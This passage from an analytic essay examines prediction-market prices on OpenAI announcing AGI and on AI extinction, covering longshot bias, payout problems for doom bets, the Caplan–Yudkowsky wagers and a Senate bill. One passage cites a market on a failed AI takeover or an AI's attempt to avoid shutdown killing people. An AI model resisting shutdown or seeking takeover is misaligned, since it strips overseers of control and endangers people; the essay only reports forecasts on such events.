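The Polymarket price could be four times too high or about right, depending on which subject an OpenAI announcement resembles. The average correction of five points seems a reasonable guess for that contract. The 44% price barely changes under any of the three corrections, because this kind of bias has little effect near 50%.

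These corrections are rough. Setting *a* to zero ignores any general lean toward Yes or No, and about half of the raw variation in *b* is estimation noise. The longest horizon group in the data also includes both contracts with five weeks left and contracts with five years left, so the true correction for a contract on 2030 could be larger.

Bigger bets also did not bring political prices closer to the truth on Kalshi. *b* was 1.19 for purchases of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts, although this pattern was not reliable on Polymarket. A skeptic with a large account might correct an AGI price, but the political data don't justify assuming this.

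### A taste for Yes

Longshot bias affects a cheap No as much as a cheap Yes, but some traders may simply prefer Yes. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. They looked in particular at what they call single-name markets, which include contracts on individual companies and would include one on an OpenAI announcement.

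Market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract on single-name markets and 0.82 cents on broader ones, according to the trade publication InGame. They won 63.4% of their single-name contracts, gaining 16.34 cents on average when they won and losing 23.13 cents when they lost. They face more traders with inside information on single-name markets, but they gain more from other people's losses on Yes than they lose to those traders. The gap between winning and losing trades on these markets widened between early 2024 and early 2026 as Kalshi grew, so extra volume did not narrow it.

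If Yes buyers in the AGI contract overpaid by the same 1.91 cents, a price of 12 cents would correspond to a chance of about 10%. A preference for Yes probably accounts for only part of that overpayment, since market makers also earn the spread from people who buy No.

The AGI contract's trades in May don't show a rush into Yes. The biggest customer took the No side and the market maker took Yes, whereas in the standard picture excited amateurs buy Yes from a calm market maker. Three days of trading are too few to establish what usually happens.

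### The contracts that expired in 2025

Polymarket's contracts on an OpenAI announcement by June 2025 and by December 2025 both resolved No, so anyone who held Yes to the end lost their whole stake. How much those buyers overpaid depends on when they bought, and most of the recorded late trades took place when the price of Yes was near zero.

In the last 25 entries for the December contract, Struct shows 12 accounts buying 614 Yes contracts at 0.1 cents each, for about 61 cents in total. In the June contract, three accounts bought about 2,480 Yes contracts at 0.1 or 0.5 cents, for roughly $6.40. One account, the closest to a habitual longshot buyer in the AGI data, bought at 0.1 cents near the end of both contracts and spent 11 cents in total.

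People looking for a safe return were betting far more. According to Struct, the account that had put about $1,990 into No near the June deadline spent another $1,480 on No at 99.9 cents. If people usually make these bets only in the last days, the bets do little to hold the price down during the months when it is quoted.

Two losses for Yes count as little more than one, because if OpenAI had announced nothing by the end of December, it had announced nothing by the end of June either. Suppose that Yes in the December contract had traded at 10 cents. No would win 90% of the time if that price was right and 95% of the time if the true chance of Yes was 5%, so a No result favors the lower figure by a factor of only 1.06. About 56 independent contracts would all have to resolve No before the results favored 5% over 10% by 20 to 1, which would take more than half a century at one new deadline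 a year.

### The contract for the end of 2026

We can learn more from how a price changes over time than from a single result. Around December 2025, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026, according to The Information. On 11 June 2026, with 203 days left, Polymarket's price was still 12%. If an announcement were equally likely on any day of the year, a chance of 11% to 15% in January should have fallen to between 6% and 9% by then.

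Believers who ignore the calendar would produce this result, and so would longshot buyers who think anything around 12 cents is cheap. But the price could also have held steady for sensible reasons. Traders may have expected an announcement late in the year, or raised their estimates as AI improved. *hurtling through 2026* reports that by early March, a full-year forecast of the length of software task AI can complete half the time already looked clearly too conservative.

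In late August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of having AGI inside the company by the end of the year. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covered the remark in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a few days after TIME published Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), based on long interviews with the company's leaders. Altman's date is close to the Polymarket deadline, but an internal system alone isn't enough to settle the contract. If traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of meeting the date and a 40% chance of then announcing it before New Year, a Yes share would be worth 16 cents.

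OpenAI also has commercial reasons to claim it has reached AGI. 新智元 argued that Altman has to make that claim before the company goes public in 2027. These reasons make an announcement more likely whatever the technology can do, but the best time for one might be just before the share sale, after the 2026 contract has expired.

Apparently no one has published an analysis of how the price responded. The head of the company is a well-informed source, so a rise alone would not show that believers had pushed the price too high. A rise that faded over the next few weeks without news to explain the decline would be better evidence.

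On the day the TIME article appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that for many tasks "we" could say we had achieved AGI. Nvidia had just reported a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which drops AI agents into unfamiliar games without telling them the rules. The test's creator, François Chollet, replied that the company's system had only cleared the public demonstration games. Because Huang limited his claim to "many tasks", it probably doesn't satisfy Kalshi's contract on any company achieving AGI. But anyone holding Yes could reasonably hope that another executive would claim AGI without that qualification, so some of the contract's 71% price reflects bets on how executives will word their claims.

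### Prices and unpaid forecasts

A consistent gap between unpaid forecasts and market prices could show that traders push prices in one direction, but only if forecasters and traders were answering the same question. Even the most similar questions available are not very similar.

| Source | Date | What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Around June 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | 26% |
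| Kalshi | Mid-2026 | Any company says it has achieved AGI before 2030 | 71% |
| Manifold | Around December 2025 | AGI arrives before 2036 | About 50% |
| Metaculus | Undated | AI passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet before 2030 | 85% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its figures in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Kalshi's 26% for the same deadline is lower, but the difference in definitions alone could explain the gap. At the middle of the project's range, 50%, Kalshi's price would be right if OpenAI had a 52% chance of announcing AGI by the end of 2027, given that somebody had built an AI that good. The required chance would be 74% at the low end of the range and 40% at the high end. All of these are believable, since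 another company could get there first or OpenAI could make its announcement a few months late. If OpenAI might also announce AGI without anyone having built so capable an AI, the required chance would be lower still.

Since nobody knows the chance of an announcement given the technology, the comparison could also hide a bias of ten points in either direction.

The comparison also depends on the date. Before the November update, even the most bullish of its authors gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, so 26% for an announcement by one particular company before 2028 was rather high by that standard. In November, all of them thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader using their forecasts as a benchmark could have called the same price too high in June and too low in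 December.

Manifold allows a comparison that doesn't involve a company's announcement. The Information reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to come before 2036 as after. If this refers to the site's main AGI question, which requires a long, adversarial Turing test, the nearest unpaid forecast is Metaculus's 85% chance that an AI will pass the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet before 2030. Manifold's users think about AI much more than most people do, yet they expected a similar event later than the unpaid forecasters did. If believers were pushing the price, Manifold's forecast should have been the earlier one. However, the two tests have different rules, and the forecasts may come from different months.

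Matching forecasts can mislead as much as differing ones if they define AGI differently. In 2021, Metaculus forecasters also expected the "first AGI" in 2036, with a 50% range of 2029 to 2059, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. But their question defined AGI as a single system that could pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the math SAT, do well on a set of language puzzles and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Alexander thought this would be easier than fully matching human intelligence.

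The most striking gap is between Kalshi's 71% chance that a company would claim AGI before 2030 and Manifold's roughly 50% chance of AGI itself before 2036. Read literally, the prices imply that traders expect a company to claim AGI years before it exists. They may be right, but Kalshi's price may also be unreliable, since traders had so little at stake.

### What if the believers are right?

A market price for AGI can be higher than the public's estimate and still be too low. Critics often compare traders with the general public because nobody can observe the true probability. Suppose the public puts the chance of AGI by some date at 10%, the market price is 24% and the true probability is 40%. The price is 14 points above the public's estimate but 16 points below the true probability, and bringing more ordinary people into the market would make it less accurate. If the true probability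 were 15%, the same price would be 9 points too high, and bringing them in would make it more accurate. A survey can measure how far traders differ from the public, but not whether the price is too high or too low.

Recent history suggests that the public's belief may well be too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score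 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

This is a serious objection to treating believers as a source of error. On the questions Todd scored, a market full of AI enthusiasts might well have been more accurate than one full of careful, neutral forecasters. Lowering its prices because the traders were unrepresentative would have made the prices less accurate.

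The objection has limits, though. The company leaders predicted too much progress, and the most committed believers may be more like them than like the experts. All the forecasts also cover one period of unusually fast progress, so many of the misses probably have the same cause. If progress slowed, the same cautious forecasters would look more accurate.

A more specific problem is that Todd's examples are about revenue and test scores, while the OpenAI contracts depend on what a company will say. Believers could have been right about how fast AI would improve in 2025 and still have lost everything they bet on Yes. *hurtling through 2026* describes a milder version of this problem. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster decided that a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top math journal had failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

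Todd's findings therefore matter most for contracts with distant deadlines, where the speed of progress could decide the outcome and longshot bias has little effect on a price like 44%. They do much less to justify paying 12 cents for a contract on an announcement within seven months. Evidence from other markets suggests that the 12-cent price is a few points too high.

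## Who bets on AI catastrophe when a Yes may never be paid?

Nobody can collect on a Yes bet if AI kills everyone, whereas anyone holding Yes on AGI when OpenAI announces it can. Even so, Manifold has many questions on whether AI will wipe out humanity, and the biggest has almost four times the volume of the site's main AGI question.

### What a share is worth to someone who wants money

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone before a deadline, and a trader puts the risk at 10%. An ordinary contract with those odds would be worth 10 cents. This one is worth nothing to the trader, whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 90%, because the trader is dead whenever it pays.

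No pays in every case where the trader is alive to spend the money, so a trader who cares only about money can treat it as a bond that pays $1 at the deadline. If money earns a yearly return *r* elsewhere and the deadline is *T* years away, No is worth buying whenever the price of Yes is above

1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

The risk of extinction doesn't appear in this formula, because extinction would wipe out the alternative investment too. If an exchange paid the same interest on open positions as other safe assets, waiting would cost traders nothing, and profit-seekers would push the price of Yes almost to zero even if the true risk were 10%.

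Mana earns no interest, so the threshold can be much higher on Manifold. The table applies the formula to three Manifold questions, assuming a 4% return elsewhere. The 2030 price comes from the related questions shown on Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*, and the other figures come from Accrue.

| Will AI wipe out humanity... | Price of Yes | Traders | Volume in mana | Date of reading | No beats a 4% return only if Yes is above |
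|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before 2030? | 4% | Unknown | Unknown | January 2025 | 18% |
| before 2060? | 12% | 209 | 283,000 | June 2026 | 73% |
| before 2100? | 14% | 814 | 4.2 million | June 2026 | 94% |

A profit-seeker has no reason to hold Yes to the deadline at any price, and no reason to buy No when the price of Yes is below the threshold in the last column. The price of Yes can therefore stay wherever traders with other motives set it between zero and that threshold. Buying No at 86% on the 2100 question earns about 0.2% a year.

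Someone who is 30 now would be over 100 when the question resolves in 2100, and Manifold would have to still exist, so hardly anyone on either side can expect to collect at the deadline. A trader can still make mana by buying Yes at 10% and reselling it at 14% after alarming news, if someone else will buy.

### What the creators of these markets say

People who create AI risk markets on Manifold know about the problem. One of them, scrooge mcduck, wrote that extinction prices "trade more like opinion polls" and that the long wait also makes No unappealing, because traders can earn more elsewhere. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov invited LessWrong readers to trade on questions such as how AI would kill everyone, and one reader replied that many of these markets were in effect "mana-weighted polls".

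A poll weighted by mana gives rich users the most votes. The user who criticized Manifold's accuracy on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 also claimed that a few very rich users had fixed the price in a handful of long-term markets, often on AI extinction. The critic thought they accepted an almost certain loss of mana to draw attention to the risk. If so, they are expressive bettors with large stakes, which is easier to imagine with play money. This would also fit the higher average volume per trader on the 2100 question, about 5,200 mana compared with 1,000 on the main AGI question. But the critic was guessing at other people's motives, and a few traders who frequently buy and resell could produce the same volume.

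Expressive buying is easier to see in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where some traders were evidently advertising or having fun. They bet on what the reason will be, and the market runs until 2200. In July 2025, after 349 people had traded, the leading answer, at 15%, was "we create a truth economy" with a link to another Manifold market. "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" was second at 14%, and a long joke about Yudkowsky's mistakes canceling out was third.

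Prices on extinction can also contradict each other without anyone correcting them. Manifold has a question on human extinction from any cause before 2030, and at one point its price was lower than the price for extinction by AI alone. Unless the two questions define extinction differently, the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one. The creator of the broader question was not surprised, and blamed people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it. Traders would normally close such a gap by buying Yes on the broader question and No on the narrower one, but here the Yes half of the trade is worthless. The creator said that the incentives that usually make prediction markets accurate make them less accurate on this subject.

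Yudkowsky tried to get around the problem by creating a question about extinction before 2030. If people are still alive at the start of 2027, the question resolves as not applicable and Manifold refunds everyone. Until then, a rise in the price adds to a Yes holder's displayed wealth, so traders are betting on what others will think. Around the start of 2025, the price was 13%, compared with about 5% on a similar question with ordinary rules. Removing the advantage of No may have raised the price, but so may Yudkowsky's readers, if they were more likely to find his question. No data separate the two explanations.

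Yes could pay in a few odd cases. The question on extinction from any cause counts only biological humans, so if everyone had been uploaded to computers, they could still collect their mana. Another Manifold user has created a market on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the relevant markets correctly.

### Paying the pessimist first

In 2017, Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI outside human control would end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan, who thinks the fear is fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not happened by then. Caplan writes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the world has not ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". The debt passes to heirs. Yudkowsky also asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky hoped to use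 Caplan's record of winning bets to keep the world from being destroyed.

This solves the payment problem, because each man receives his money when he can spend it. But it turns the bet into a loan. Doubling $100 in 13 years requires a real return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that.

In 2026 Caplan made the same kind of bet with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. He reports paying $250 for a promise of $500, again adjusted for inflation and due in January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Because repayment is due less than four years after the bet, the implied interest rate is at least 19% a year.

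How much each bet reveals about the pessimist's beliefs depends on how much the pessimist discounts future money. The table shows the chance of doom before 2030 at which the pessimist would break even.

| How fast the pessimist discounts future money | Yudkowsky, 2017 | Colbourn, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 50% |
| 2% a year | 35% | About 46% |
| 5% a year | 6% | About 40% |

So Yudkowsky could have accepted his bet with a fairly low estimate of the risk, while Colbourn's is hard to justify financially without a high one. Even a high estimate doesn't justify such a bet if the pessimist can get an ordinary loan. A bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either, so a 5% bank loan is a better deal than borrowing from Caplan at 19%, whatever the risk. Caplan makes a similar point, saying he has never met a believer in doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the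 final years.

Colbourn said that the signal sent by a bet mattered as well as the odds. In an earlier wager, an opponent who thought extinction extremely unlikely gave €10,000 in advance to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn said a smaller sum would not have had the same impact. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, and to sell a rental house if necessary, but found it difficult to guarantee that an opponent would be paid.

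An exchange would have the same difficulty with every pessimist. Someone who expects the world to end in 2029 has no reason to keep savings for 2030, and a stranger can't rely on that person's reputation. The exchange would therefore demand collateral. But a pessimist who receives $100 and must deposit $200 has $100 less to spend before the end than if they had never bet.

A liquid market in such promises would not measure the risk very well either. Before 2010, Yudkowsky proposed one in which people who expected a later apocalypse would pay those who expected an earlier one, for example an ounce of gold a year, and would be repaid a larger amount once the earlier date had passed. Robin Hanson objected that the prices would mostly reflect interest rates, and Yudkowsky came to agree. A commenter added that an elderly person who cared nothing for heirs might take the early money without believing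 in any apocalypse.

### Would the Senate's bill ban extinction contracts?

The US Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote on November 19, 2026. It was the first bill aimed at prediction markets to pass either chamber of Congress, according to Grigera Naón's *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (2026). The House has not yet acted on it.

Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act, banning prediction-market wagers on war* (2026) explains that the bill would stop federally registered exchanges from listing or clearing contracts that expressly refer to terrorism, assassination, war or US military operations, or that depend on an individual's death. InternetUA's *Сенат США підтримав заборону ставок на війни, теракти та смерті* (2026) adds that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission could extend the ban to similar events, and that the bill creates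 no new criminal penalties or fines.

A contract on AI wiping out humanity doesn't clearly fit either category. It would settle on everyone's death, which includes each individual's, but the second category seems to be about bets on a particular person. The commission could probably cover such a contract by declaring extinction a similar event, and existing rules let it block some types of contract.

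The bill would more clearly affect bets on disasters after which winners could still be paid. It would ban a contract on a terrorist attack carried out with AI. Kendiukhov's Manifold questions on a military operation to slow AI development would be illegal on a registered exchange if they referred to US forces, though Manifold uses play money and so presumably falls outside the bill. Kalshi's contract on whether a major AI company will pause research for safety reasons appears to be allowed.

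### What is money worth after AGI?

If AGI goes well, traders will be alive to collect, but a dollar may be worth more or less to them than it is now. Let *m* be the value of a dollar after AGI compared with a dollar in a world without it. A trader who puts the chance of AGI at *q* will pay up to

qm / (qm + 1 − q)

for Yes. With *q* at 30% and *m* at 1, that is 30 cents. If AI makes nearly everything cheap and a dollar matters only a tenth as much, the trader will pay just 4 cents. If a dollar matters three times as much, the trader will pay 56.

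AI could make money either less or more valuable to a bettor. Under a well-behaved superintelligence, money might matter only for the few things that remain scarce, such as prestige goods. But AI could also destroy the value of people's labor and leave them dependent on what they own. Some writers think that whole galaxies could be for sale soon afterward. In Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, Karnofsky wins the same $5,000 whether the world economy quadruples or halves. He would presumably need the money much more if the economy halved, but it might also be harder to collect then.

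This has little bearing on the 12-cent price of Polymarket's AGI contract, because OpenAI could announce AGI without changing what a dollar buys the next day. The effect should be larger for contracts that require AI to have transformed the economy, but whether it raises or lowers their prices depends on how traders imagine life after that transformation.

Fear of extinction could also distort the prices of contracts on policies meant to prevent it. Suppose a trader sees a 20% chance that a government will impose a moratorium on AI development, and expects a 90% chance of survival with one and 50% without. The trader survives and wins a Yes bet in 18% of all cases, and survives and loses it in 40%. If only the cases with survival matter to the trader, Yes is worth buying at up to 31 cents on the dollar. People who fear extinction could therefore keep the price of a moratorium above their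 own estimate of its chances while trading purely for profit. Some of them object that money might be most useful to them while the outcome is still undecided, and that they would rather spend it on campaigning than tie it up in a bet. There is no sign yet that anyone trades this way on a large scale.

### Disasters that leave people to collect

A Yes share on a smaller disaster can pay out like any other contract. Accrue's June 2026 listing shows Manifold traders giving a 27% chance that a failed AI takeover, or an AI's attempt to avoid being shut down, will kill more than 100 people before 2050. Only 54 people had traded in that market.

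The payment problem gradually returns as the disaster gets larger. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* was priced at 5% in March 2025, with seven traders. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, pointed out that in most cases where this happened, AI would have killed everyone. Yes can pay out only in the remaining cases. If extinction has a 9% chance and a smaller disaster that still meets the threshold has a 1% chance, the event has a 10% chance, but a profit-seeker would pay only about 1.1 cents for Yes.

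For comparison, prices for survivable disasters show how Manifold's users bet when Yes can pay. Around the start of 2025, those users gave a 32% chance that AI would cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey, ending in June 2026, that asked AI experts and superforecasters about a milder event: at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups put the chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031.

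Manifold's price was about twice the institute's forecast, even though Manifold's question required more deaths and had an earlier deadline. The comparison is rough because the questions are worded differently and the forecasts were made more than a year apart. But Yes can pay on this question, so the payment problem can't explain the high price. Manifold's users may be more worried about AI than the institute's forecasters, or more inclined to buy Yes on anything, and either would also raise prices on extinction questions.

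Thin trading also causes pricing errors. In scrooge mcduck's series on the size of an AI disaster before 2029, the price for at least 10,000 deaths was once 56%, higher than the 55% price for at least 1,000.

### Forecasters who don't have to collect

Unpaid forecasters hold no shares that extinction could make worthless. A scoring rule can't reward them after extinction either, but they can still state a view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament the institute ran on such risks from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

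Respondents to the 2026 survey answered questions about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, under different assumptions about progress. They were not asked about extinction.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

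In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Even then, the median expert gives a 10% chance that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of people by 2100. That is below Manifold's 14% for extinction, although killing everyone is much harder. The creator of Manifold's question on extinction from any cause once quoted Metaculus forecasts of a 75% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, and a 40% chance that deaths on that scale would end in extinction. Applied to the median expert's 10%, those figures give a 3% chance of extinction.

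Part of the gap comes from comparing a price with a median. In the 2022 tournament, forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after leaving out seven people who answered zero. When opinions are this spread out, a few high estimates can pull the average far above the median, and a market price is closer to a weighted average. The gap also depends on which experts are asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk were more pessimistic than Manifold's traders, giving a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2100.

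Some Manifold users have instead tried to create questions that can be settled by asking people for their opinions. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* pays if the median answer in the next large survey of AI experts is above 5%, and stood at 69% in May 2026. Traders can collect on a Yes, but they are betting on what experts will say. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* will be settled by a poll of experts in 2100 about the risk people should have assigned in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. It was at 38% in September 2025, after only 17 people had traded a total of 388 mana. Everyone polled will know that humanity survived, which may make the danger look smaller than it was.

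The people who trade extinction questions almost certainly push the price of Yes above what it would be if set only by profit-seekers, who have no reason to hold Yes to the end. They probably also keep the price above most superforecasters' estimates. But if the true risk by 2100 is 25%, a price of 14% is too low, and more profit-seeking traders would lower it further.
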